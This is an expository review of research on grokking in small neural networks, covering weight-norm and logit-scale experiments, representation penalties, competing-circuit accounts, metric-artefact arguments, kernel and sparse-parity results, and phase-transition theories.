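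The few directions that dominate at low entropy may have nothing to do with the rule. The researchers also measured how well the main directions matched waves in $a+b$. In the transformers trained modulo 97, this match rose gradually to an average of 0.62 at the grokking step, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the MLP, a similar measure never exceeded about 0.05. These measures therefore distinguished the transformers from the MLP, which would have appeared to have generalised if judged by entropy alone.

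The researchers suspect that MLPs lack the transformer's tendency to learn Fourier features. But *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, which three of them also worked on, reports MLPs that grok addition modulo 41. Using an MLP evidently doesn't prevent grokking, so comparing MLPs that grok with MLPs that don't would be more informative.

### Holding the weight norm at a chosen value

In ordinary runs, the norm at grokking is nearly constant. For MLPs learning addition modulo 59, it stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction varied from 30% to 65%. It looks as though the network has to reach a critical norm.

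*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tests this with a clamp. After each training step, the researchers multiplied all weights by one number so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of its usual value at grokking. Runs with different clamps shared their initial weights, training pairs and early training. The median grokking steps were:

| Held norm ($\rho$) | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
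|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85) | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm in the table, so none of these values is critical. The held norm instead determined how long grokking took:

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.6 \text{ for } 0.85 \le \rho \le 1.25.$$

Raising the held norm by 10% of its usual value roughly doubles the number of steps before grokking. A shared $\alpha$ of about 7.5 fits four moduli from 41 to 71 when the norm is measured relative to its usual value for each modulus. At $\rho = 1.30$, the networks grokked sooner than the formula predicts.

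The paper contrasts a 19-fold effect of the norm with a twofold effect of the learning rate. In the table, however, raising the learning rate eightfold at the usual norm made grokking 3.2 times as fast.

The clamp also shows that a delay can look like prevention if training ends too soon. At a learning rate of 0.001, no network held at $\rho = 1.30$ grokked before step 20,000. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

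Holding the norm at its usual value caused almost no delay, which suggests that repeated rescaling doesn't itself delay grokking. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect because the norm drifted back, so a low norm at the start is not enough to speed up grokking.

The law holds for a transformer without LayerNorm, but with $\alpha \approx 15$. With LayerNorm, the total norm no longer clearly controls the delay, because LayerNorm largely cancels changes in the scale of earlier weights. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few of many input bits, holding the norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay.

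Grokking does not require a critical norm, and it may not require a threshold entropy either. The evidence for both thresholds is that the measure has similar values whenever ordinary networks grok. For the norm, the values were similar because training usually brings networks to that range, but networks can grok without reaching it.

### The size of the logits explains most of the norm's effect

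Clamping the norm also affects the logits. Larger weights produce larger logits, which make the network more confident in its memorised answers. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes very small and does little to change the network.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the weight norm from the scale of the logits by dividing the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so changing it doesn't change the norm. For $p = 59$, holding the norm 15% higher raised the median grokking step from 3,675 to 12,600. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 at that higher norm lowered the median to 3,450. The networks still memorised their training pairs by about step 200, so the higher temperature shortened the plateau before grokking rather than speeding up training in general.

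Truong matched the logits to their original size, which removed 83% of the extra delay for $p = 59$ and 89% for $p = 97$. Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, logit size explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking step, and the norm added only 1–2%. Truong measured logit size at the grokking step, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment.

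In another test, Truong made four copies of a network at step 800, after memorisation, and treated each differently. For $p = 59$, the median number of further steps to grokking was:

| Treatment after step 800 | Further steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| Norm held about 13% lower | 1,525 |
| Norm free to change | 4,225 |
| Norm held at its current value | 7,200 |
| Norm held 15% higher | 24,162 |

This is a good design for an intervention because everything before the split is identical, and three of the copies undergo the same kind of rescaling. The difference between those three must come from the norm they are held at, or from something that changes with it, such as logit size.

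The logit explanation applies only to cross-entropy. With a squared-error loss, which fixes the target size of the outputs, raising the norm still delayed grokking by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and Truong could not identify the reason.

### Steering the dimension of the representation

Kazanskii tried to speed up grokking by compressing the hidden representations. The method, GeomDR, adds a penalty to the training loss. If $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_d$ are the variances of a layer's activations along its main directions, the penalty for that layer is

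$$\sum_{j=d^*+1}^{d} \mu_j,$$

where $d^*$ is the number of directions the network may use freely. For the main MLP experiments, the penalty was switched on at step 2,000, after a period of ordinary training.

On addition modulo 97, GeomDR cut the average grokking step of the MLPs from 362,100 to 6,900, a 52-fold speedup. Transformers grokked only 1.5 to 2 times as fast with it, depending on the task. The MLP baseline was unusually slow because it used a weak weight decay of 0.1. Raising the weight decay to 1.0 without GeomDR brought the average down to 27,200 steps, so GeomDR is about four times as fast as well-tuned weight decay.

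The penalty clearly affects grokking, but it is less clear that it does so by lowering the dimension. In ordinary runs, as noted above, the deepest layer's participation ratio halves long before grokking. The penalty brought this collapse and grokking much closer together:

| Training | Collapse | Grokking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19,100 | 283,400 | 264,300 |
| GeomDR, $d^* = 64$ | 3,700 | 5,900 | 2,200 |
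| GeomDR, $d^* = 16$ | 3,900 | 6,900 | 3,000 |

If halving the dimension were enough to cause grokking within about 3,000 steps, the ordinary networks should have grokked by about step 22,000. They took more than ten times as long. Either their dimension had to fall further, or the penalty had another effect that mattered more.

Stronger compression didn't help either. With 128 directions in each hidden layer, networks grokked at about step 7,000 whether $d^*$ was 16 or 64, but took 15,000 to 18,000 steps on average when it was 8 or less. In transformers twice or four times the usual width, most runs with a $d^*$ of 4 failed to grok within 200,000 steps, although every ordinary network of those widths grokked.

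The penalty may also change the overall size of the activations. Halving all of them would cut the penalty to a quarter without changing the participation ratio. It could also shrink the logits, and Truong found that shrinking the logits speeds up grokking. Kazanskii didn't match the norm or the logits between runs, and doesn't claim that dimension is the only cause.

Mehendale and Chopra found that low rank doesn't help, but they put a hard limit on the weights from the start, while Kazanskii penalised variance in the activations after a period of free training. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other. Both count against the view that fewer dimensions always mean earlier grokking.

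### The same penalty with different content

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained models on addition modulo 97 for up to 50,000 epochs, with an added loss that pulls together the representations of training pairs in the same group and pushes other pairs apart. Howe varied the groups while keeping the form and strength of the loss fixed, a control that the entropy and dimension experiments lack.

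| Training | Networks that grokked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 |
| Groups share the same $a+b$ | 22 of 30 |
| Groups share the same $a-b$ | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups of the same sizes | 0 of 20 |
| No groups, but the weight norms from the $a+b$ runs | 0 of 15 |

Groups based on $a-b$ are wrong for addition, but a network can represent them with the same waves. Random groups can only be memorised. The geometric pressure was the same in each case, so its effect on grokking must depend on what the network has to represent. The correct groups made grokking less reliable than ordinary training, although at the highest strength they sped up most runs, by up to 2.75 times.

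The grouping loss also doubled or tripled the weight norm. When Howe imposed those norms on ordinary training, the logits became extremely large and no network grokked. Networks trained with correct groups had the same norms but much less confident outputs, and most grokked. This fits Truong's finding that logit size matters more than the norm itself. But small logits aren't enough for grokking, because networks trained with random groups were no more confident and never grokked.

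### Do the norm and entropy results conflict?

The clamp experiments show that the norm affects the delay. The mixing experiment shows a delay even when the norm is matched, so mixing doesn't act only through the norm. These results are compatible because a delay can have several causes, and neither result rules out an effect of the norm or of entropy.

The evidence for the norm is much stronger, because the researchers set it directly and the delay changed in both directions by a predictable amount. The mixing experiment shows that mixing delays grokking, but not that entropy is the reason. Runs with the same norm can still have logits of different sizes, so mixing could act through logit size. To compare the two explanations, researchers could apply several strengths of mixing at several fixed norms, keep the logits the same size, and check whether entropy still predicts the delay.

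A measure can be a proven cause of the delay without being a control parameter or an order parameter. When water boils in a kettle, the heater's power determines how long it takes, temperature and pressure (the control parameters) determine whether water or steam is stable, and density (the order parameter) shows which is present. The held norm acts like the heater's power. Over the tested range, it changes when a network groks but usually not whether it does, so it isn't a control parameter that moves networks between memorising and generalising. It isn't an order parameter either, because networks generalise at norms of both 46 and 71.

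An order parameter doesn't have to cause the change it identifies. Density distinguishes steam from water without making the water boil, and a fall in rank could likewise identify networks that have generalised even if it is only a by-product. Spectral entropy has a more serious problem, because a low value doesn't always mean that a network has generalised. An MLP with an entropy of 0.15 had only memorised, while transformers near 0.6 had learned the rule.

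## How gradual internal change produces a jump in accuracy

During the plateau, the excluded loss and several other internal measures change steadily while test accuracy hardly moves. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so the correct answer's logit can rise relative to the others for thousands of steps without affecting accuracy until it becomes the largest.

### A steady signal and a steep curve

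A simplified calculation, made up as an illustration and not taken from any study, gives an idea of how steep the rise can be. In a network that adds modulo 113, suppose the logits of the 112 wrong answers vary around zero with independent Gaussian noise. The right answer's logit is $s$ noise-widths (standard deviations) above zero. It exceeds any one wrong logit with probability $\Phi(s)$, the share of a bell curve that lies below $s$, so it exceeds all of them with probability

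$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(s)^{112}.$$

Let $s$ start at zero and grow by 0.5 every 1,000 steps:

| Step | $s$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 0.04% |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 7,000 | 3.5 | 97% |

The signal grows at a constant rate, but most of the rise in accuracy happens within 3,000 steps. Accuracy plateaus before this rise because the correct answer has to outscore 112 wrong ones. With only one wrong answer, accuracy would start at 50% and reach 84% by step 2,000.

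The calculation assumes that the right answer's logit is the same on every test pair. If that logit had its own noise of the same size, accuracy would start at chance level and climb from 8% at $s = 1$ to 97% at about $s = 4.6$, taking more than twice as long. A sharp rise therefore requires most test pairs to cross their thresholds at about the same time.

In this example, the growing signal would show up in the test loss much earlier than in accuracy. When the noise is large, the loss on a pair is roughly the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The highest of the 112 wrong logits averages about 2.5 noise-widths. Between $s = 0$ and $s = 2$, the test loss would therefore fall by almost four-fifths, while accuracy would rise only to 8%.

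### Two circuits that trade places

In a real network, much of the noise on test pairs is left over from memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that has memorised the training answers and one that computes the rule, both of which contribute to the same logits.

A small simulation represents each circuit as a fixed lookup table multiplied by an adjustable weight. On a training pair, both tables give the right answer, so the right answer's logit is $w_G + w_M$, where $w_G$ is the generalising circuit's weight and $w_M$ the memorising circuit's. On a test pair, the generalising table adds $w_G$ to the right answer's logit and the memorising table adds $w_M$ to a wrong answer's. Suppose $w_G$ rises from 4 to 6 while $w_M$ falls from 6 to 4 at the same rate. The right answer's logit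 on training pairs stays at 10, but every test answer switches from wrong to right when the two weights pass each other at 5.

Weight decay drives the shift from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, as in Nanda and colleagues' account of cleanup. It favours the more efficient circuit, the one that needs smaller weights to produce logits of a given size. Grokking requires the generalising circuit to be more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In the simulation, the generalising circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising circuit. When Varma and colleagues made it less efficient than the memorising circuit, it never grew. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell with the training loss.

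Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. Memorising each additional answer requires larger weights, whereas the rule is the same however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues confirmed both points in transformers learning addition modulo 113. They concluded that the circuits must be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and that a network should lose the rule if it continues training on fewer pairs than that. This happened in their experiments, and they call it "ungrokking". Final test accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, which was the same for every weight decay they tried.

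Getting a network to stop at intermediate accuracy was much harder. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy. An example run reached 83%. One proposed reason is that accuracy changes sharply with the ratio of the two circuits' strengths, as it does in the simulation. Other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so the rise is not always fast.

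The theory relies on weight decay, but the networks of Gromov and of Power and colleagues grokked without it, so the theory is incomplete. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. They also do not explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly.

### The case that the metric creates the jump

If the jump comes from measuring steady progress by accuracy, a different measure of performance might remove it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about "emergent abilities", which small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have.

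Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $q$, and the answer has $L$ digits. If the digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $q^L$, while the expected number of wrong digits is $L(1-q)$. For five digits, the two measures give very different impressions:

| Chance of getting a digit right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
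| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they instead counted the digits they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models were slightly better than chance.

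Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is the right one. For a second family of models, LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored the probability the model gave to the right option. They also produced an apparent jump in image-reconstruction networks, which improved smoothly with size, by scoring them on the share of images with an error below a cutoff.

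The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that emergent abilities disappear under other metrics, and calls one of Schaeffer and colleagues' criteria for emergence "notably stringent". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of accuracy as a metric and uses continuous internal measures, but still reports discontinuous changes. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they don't rule out real ones.

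Their evidence compares finished models of different sizes, whereas grokking happens within one training run. The formula $q^L$ doesn't apply to modular addition either, because the answer is a single symbol. But the broader objection still holds, because accuracy on modular addition depends only on whether the most probable answer is correct.

### A linear model that groks

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) describes a case of grokking that the accuracy metric explains completely. A fixed random linear function, the teacher, generates the targets. Another linear function, the student, learns to match them from $N$ examples, each with $d$ random inputs. The student has no rule to learn beyond the linear function itself, and no hidden layer in which features could form.

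A prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff $\varepsilon$. For a single output, the errors follow a bell curve whose variance is the loss $\mathcal{L}$, so accuracy is an explicit function of the loss:

$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\mathcal{L}}}\right).$$

Here erf is the error function. The formula gives an accuracy of 8% when the loss is 100 times the cutoff, 25% at 10 times, 68% when the two are equal and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the cutoff. The same formula applies to training and test data, so training accuracy rises first only because the training loss reaches the cutoff first.

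The test loss is higher because the training inputs vary very little in some directions. An error along such a direction barely affects the training loss, so the gradient corrects it slowly, but it counts fully on new inputs. Late in training, both losses fall exponentially at the same rate, with the test loss $1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$ times as high, where $\lambda = d/N$. For a learning rate $\eta$, the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is about

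$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt\lambda}}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt\lambda)^2}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, ten examples per input dimension ($\lambda = 0.1$) give a delay of about 40 steps. With barely more examples than dimensions ($\lambda = 0.9$), the delay is about 56,000 steps. With fewer examples than dimensions, some directions never appear in the training data, so the test loss can't fall to zero.

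Nothing special happens to the student when the test loss passes the cutoff. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how they define accuracy, not a change from memorisation to understanding. They also point out that accuracy is usually not an explicit function of the loss.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and Gaussian processes, and lengthens the delay before test accuracy rises by adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* uses that technique to make a small network grok on the parity of bits. The sharpness of the rise varied with the length of the delay in similar ways in this network and in the model of Levi and colleagues. The two may share a mechanism, but this similarity isn't enough to show that the network's jump is also an artefact of using accuracy as the measure.

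This explanation doesn't fit the usual modular addition networks well. If the progress were hidden only because accuracy doesn't reflect it, the test loss should fall during the plateau, as it does in the linear model. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the test loss stayed flat while the Fourier circuit formed and then dropped suddenly.

### When the loss stays flat too

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found a clearer example in a system that isn't a neural network. They used kernel machines, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed notion of similarity, but a recursive feature machine updates it repeatedly:

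1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data exactly, by solving a set of linear equations.
2. Measure how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in each direction of the input, averaged over the training data. The result is a matrix called the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
3. Use the square root of this matrix as the new measure of similarity, so that influential directions count more, and return to step 1.

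The training loss is zero after every iteration, so it can't be used to track progress. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed constant for about the first eight iterations. Both then improved sharply, and accuracy reached 100%. Mallinar and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answer's output alone, in case averaging over all 61 outputs was hiding an improvement, and found that it was flat too.

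The feature matrix, however, changed from the beginning. For addition, the part that relates the first number to the second became more and more like a circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 2\\ 2 & 5 & 1\\ 1 & 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonals of such a matrix are constant if they wrap around at the edges. Mallinar and colleagues measured the variation along these diagonals, divided by the squared size of the matrix, and called the result the circulant deviation. It is zero for the matrix above. In their experiments, it improved almost linearly over roughly the first ten iterations. (For multiplication and division, they first had to relabel the numbers by their logarithms.)

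A second measure, the similarity between the current feature matrix and the final one, also improved almost linearly at first. This is weaker evidence because the similarity always ends at 1, whatever the machine learns.

They also tested whether circulant structure is sufficient for generalisation. An ordinary kernel machine, which never updates its features, learned modular arithmetic easily once its inputs had been multiplied by a matrix with random circulant blocks. With the same transformation, a neural network trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while a network with ordinary inputs hadn't done so after 3,000. The slow change in the feature matrix therefore matters for generalisation.

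These results show that a smoother metric doesn't always reveal gradual improvement inside a network. The test loss responds smoothly to the network's outputs, but the outputs can depend on the features in a strongly nonlinear way. The features can then improve for some time before any measure of the outputs improves. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that such jumps are not generally a mirage in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense.

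Across models trained on different amounts of data, test accuracy rose fairly sharply at a training fraction of about 25%, but test loss improved gradually. The jump across training fractions may therefore be an artifact of measuring accuracy, even though the jump during training isn't. This matters for studies that use the training fraction as a control parameter.

The feature machine groks without weight decay or competing circuits, so the theory of Varma and colleagues can't explain grokking in general, though it could still be right about networks with weight decay. The learned features also weren't low-rank, although a rank-4 solution exists, which is another reason not to expect every system that generalises to compress its representation.

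The evidence from neural networks was less clear. In networks with one hidden layer, the feature measures improved for five to ten epochs while the test loss stayed high, but the circulant deviation was slow to start improving for addition and subtraction. Like the key frequencies, both measures have the weakness of requiring either the finished model or an understanding of its solution.

### Sparse parity: proofs of hidden progress

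Researchers have proved that error can stay flat while a network makes steady progress on a simpler task, sparse parity. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ bits matter. Finding most of them does not improve accuracy, because the product of any other set of bits matches the label exactly half the time.

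Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn this task after a long period of apparently random performance. Two results are evidence against the explanation that training searches at random until it finds the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of a million trials did. The time to learn also depended heavily on the initial weights and very little on the order of the examples.

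The gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start. For a single neuron with all weights equal to 1, Barak and colleagues proved that the average gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant bits by an amount of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. This difference is far too small to affect the error, but large enough to identify the relevant bits from about $n^{k-1}$ examples.

They also proved that an ordinary two-layer network learns the task if its initial weights have a particular form and each training step uses on the order of $n^k$ examples. A single step with that many examples is enough to identify the relevant bits, so this proof doesn't explain a long plateau.

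A second proof does, for a simplified network. The input consists of $k$ equal groups of bits with one relevant bit in each, and the network multiplies together one weighted sum per group. On average, training changes only the relevant weights, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight $w$ grows at the rate $w^2$, which gives $w = 1/(1-t)$ if $t = 1$ is the time when the weight becomes infinite. If each group has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant ones add noise of about 100 to each sum, and the error can be calculated:

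| Time $t$ | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | close to 0 |

The weight has doubled by the halfway point and grown tenfold by $t = 0.9$, but the error is still almost 50%. Barak and colleagues proved that for $k \ge 3$, the share of time spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the groups grow. For three groups, the remaining share shrinks like one over the square root of the group size. The error curve is steep partly because of the threshold and partly because the weight's growth accelerates, unlike in the steady-signal example.

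In ordinary networks, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value grew gradually while the loss and accuracy were flat. This distance behaved differently in networks trained on noise, which makes it better evidence of progress than a measure that rises in every run.

Barak and colleagues' main experiments and proofs aren't about grokking, because the network sees new examples at every step and has nothing to memorise. The training loss is flat too. When they reused a small fixed set of examples and added weight decay, the networks did grok, but the proofs don't cover this case.

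### Features that the output layer can't yet use

Golwala suggested that a network organises its features before its output layer can use them. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* tests this idea by fitting a new output layer at different points in training, though its networks are trained with an unusual method.

The study starts from the fact that a network can have perfect training accuracy at many different training losses. With 31 possible answers, the loss can be anywhere between 0 and $\ln 31$, about 3.4, depending on the network's confidence. If weight decay keeps that confidence from growing, the loss can level off well above zero while the features continue to change.

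The researchers measured those features in two ways. The Fourier fraction is the share of the hidden neurons' variation that depends only on $a+b$. To compute it, they average each neuron's output over all pairs with the same sum and subtract the neuron's overall mean. If $\bar h_m(a+b)$ is the result for neuron $m$, and $h_m(a,b)$ is its original output minus the same mean, then

$$A_H = \frac{\sum_{m,a,b} \bar h_m(a+b)^2}{\sum_{m,a,b} h_m(a,b)^2}.$$

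A network's Fourier fraction doesn't have to reach 1 for the network to be accurate. In Gromov's solution, the unwanted waves keep it at 0.4. The fraction averages $1/(p+1)$ for features pointing in random directions, or 0.03 for $p = 31$.

The other measure is the refit. At intervals during training, the researchers fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs and a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the remaining pairs. They never put this layer into the network, so it did not affect training.

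#### What the two theorems prove

Both theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, trained with updates whose length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent slows down as the gradient shrinks, but the weights in these networks keep moving as long as the gradient isn't zero. In the hidden layer, each update also moves the weights equally far along every singular direction of the gradient.

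The first theorem uses a specially chosen training set, the pairs for which $b-a$ is a nonzero perfect square modulo $p$, which make up just under half of all pairs. The theorem holds for every prime from 101 upwards, but for $p = 101$ it requires at least 515,302 hidden neurons, and the weights must start in a specially constructed region. From there, training accuracy stays perfect and the loss stays within 0.0201 of $\ln p$, while test accuracy rises from 0 to 100% and the Fourier fraction grows by more than 0.0998.

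The construction resembles cleanup more than learning, because one group of neurons already computes the right answers at the start, by a small margin. A second group produces wrong answers on test pairs only, and a third affects no answers but adds activity unrelated to $a+b$. Weight decay shrinks the second and third groups, so the correct neurons eventually determine the test answers. The theorem proves that accuracy can jump while the training loss is nearly constant, but not that a network can form the correct neurons during training.

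The second theorem applies to a random training set that includes each pair with probability 4/5. The training loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily low but not zero. The network's test accuracy stays low until a chosen final step and is high at that step. But the refit is accurate from the first update onwards, and the Fourier fraction rises at every step.

This theorem also needs a constructed starting point, along with $p^2(p-1)^2$ hidden neurons and a prime $p$ above some unknown size. It holds with probability at least $1 - 2/\sqrt{p}$ over the choice of training set. The refit improves because the useful features become stronger relative to the others, which changes the solution that the penalty favours. No new information is needed, since the initial features can already express every function of $a$ and $b$. Neither theorem shows that a network with ordinary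 random weights would ever reach these starting points.

#### Twenty networks with random starting weights

The main experiment used random starting weights, 512 hidden neurons and addition modulo 31, with 768 training pairs and 193 test pairs. The researchers trained 20 networks and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed beforehand.

| | Start of window | End of window |
|---|---|---|
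| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |
| Test accuracy | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |

Within this window, the training loss of each network varied by only 6.3% to 7.8%. At update 6,000, the refit had a test accuracy above 70%, while no network had passed 5.7%. The refit reached 90% by update 6,500 in every run, but the networks took until updates 9,631 to 11,665. The hidden layer could therefore support 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network reached it.

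Most of the rise in the Fourier fraction came from a decline in other activity. Variation that depended on $a+b$ grew by only 22% to 31% during the window, while total variation fell to about a fifth of its starting value. The refit's penalty has a fixed strength, so the refit's accuracy depends on the size of the features as well as their direction, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show that the network's own output layer gradually follows the refit.

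The starting point and settings were also unusual. The first layer's weights began at 24 times their normal scale. An initial search of 96 networks at $p = 17$ found no suitable settings, so the settings and window came from a second search of 48 networks. For primes of 47 and above, none of 30 networks with one hidden layer met the study's combined criterion for a flat loss, better features and generalisation. Networks with three to five hidden layers met it in 117 of 120 runs at $p = 31$. With a normalised gradient in place of the special hidden-layer update, these deeper networks still generalised, but their training loss kept falling as they did. The loss can therefore stay flat during grokking, but this depends on the optimiser.

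#### The refit can also come last

In one-block transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the same kind of refit reached 50% test accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network did. The refit gives equal weight to all 56 frequencies, while the transformer's final representation carried only 7 to 13 of them at that stage. A refit restricted to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data reached 50% before the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates.

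The network's own logits, restricted to the same eight frequencies, led by about as much. The original output layer in these transformers could already use the features, but memorised terms hid the result, as in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

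## Theories that predict a first-order or a continuous transition

Three theories use simplified models to predict whether grokking is a transition and, if so, what kind. Two predict that a quantity inside the network jumps, and the third predicts that test error falls continuously to zero. These predictions describe different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### Neurons with two possible states

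In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) study networks with one hidden layer. In their first task, the network receives a random input $x$ and has to output $z - 0.3(z^3 - 3z)$, where $z = w^* \cdot x$ and $w^*$ is a "teacher" direction. To learn the cubic part efficiently, the network's neurons have to line up with $w^*$. The order parameter is one neuron's overlap with the teacher, $\Phi = w \cdot w^*$, where $w$ is that neuron's input weight vector.

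Rubin and colleagues add random noise to every training step and train until the distribution of weights stops changing. At this equilibrium, they can calculate how likely each overlap is without following the course of training. With $d$ input dimensions, the probability of $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$, where

$$S(\Phi) = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,q\,(b - 2cq)^2, \qquad q = \frac{\Phi^2}{1 + 2\sigma_w^2 + 2\Phi^2}.$$

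$S$ is called the effective action, and the most likely overlaps are those that minimize it. The first term penalizes moving the weights away from zero, and $\sigma_w^2$ sets how much they vary without data. The second term rewards reducing the network's error, where $b$ and $c$ are the linear and cubic parts of the target that the network still gets wrong. Because $c$ is negative here, further alignment reduces the error more when a neuron is already partly aligned.

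The strength of this benefit depends on

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $N$ the number of neurons, $\sigma^2$ the noise and $\sigma_a^2$ the scale of the output weights. More data, less noise or a narrower network all raise $u$. At low $u$, the only minimum that matters is at $\Phi = 0$, where neurons ignore the teacher. At about $u = 30.2$, two more minima, near $\Phi = 1$ and $\Phi = -1$, become equally low.

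### A first-order transition without a jump in error

The second task is addition modulo $P$ with Gromov's network, and its action is easier to calculate by hand. The order parameter is now the squared strength $r$ of one Fourier frequency in a neuron's weights, which at the minima is the same for both inputs. Its action, which $P$ multiplies in the exponent, is

$$S(r) = r - g r^2 + \frac{\gamma}{3} r^3, \qquad g = \frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4}\,a^2.$$

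Here $a$ is the size of the remaining error, which is 1 when the network has learned nothing. The last term is an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues chose to keep the calculation simple. They report similar behaviour with a more natural penalty.

Setting $\gamma = 3$ as an illustration gives round numbers:

| $g$ | Position of the second minimum | Action there (it is 0 at $r = 0$) |
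|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | |
| 1.8 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 1.19 | −0.24 |

The second minimum appears away from zero and then becomes the lower of the two, so the most likely value of $r$ jumps. The jump becomes sharp in the limit of large $P$. At $P = 401$, an action of 0.16 already makes the second state roughly $10^{28}$ times less likely than the first.

But the neurons don't all switch at once. When some of them adopt the frequency, the error $a$ falls, which lowers $g$ and removes the advantage of switching, so the network stays near the tie with some neurons in each state. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressed steam, in which droplets form gradually while liquid and vapour coexist. They call this state the mixed phase and identify its beginning with grokking.

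In the numerical solution for $P = 401$, the mixed phase begins when the noise $\sigma^2$ falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the error falls from 1 to about 0.7. The whole network's error has a kink but no jump where the mixed phase begins, even though a single neuron's frequency strength changes discontinuously.

### What Rubin and colleagues checked in trained networks

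The experiment with the cubic teacher used an ensemble of 200 networks at each of several sizes. The standard size had 700 neurons, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples, and the other sizes scaled these numbers up or down together. Before the transition, the measured distribution of overlaps was closer to the predicted one in larger networks. The cubic part of the output began to grow at a noise of about 0.18, and this onset was sharper in larger networks. The experiment used only five noise levels, 0.05 apart, so it supports the predicted sharpening but doesn't trace the transition closely.

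The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, while the corresponding infinitely wide network would need about half a million. This difference is good evidence that the transition involves learning useful features.

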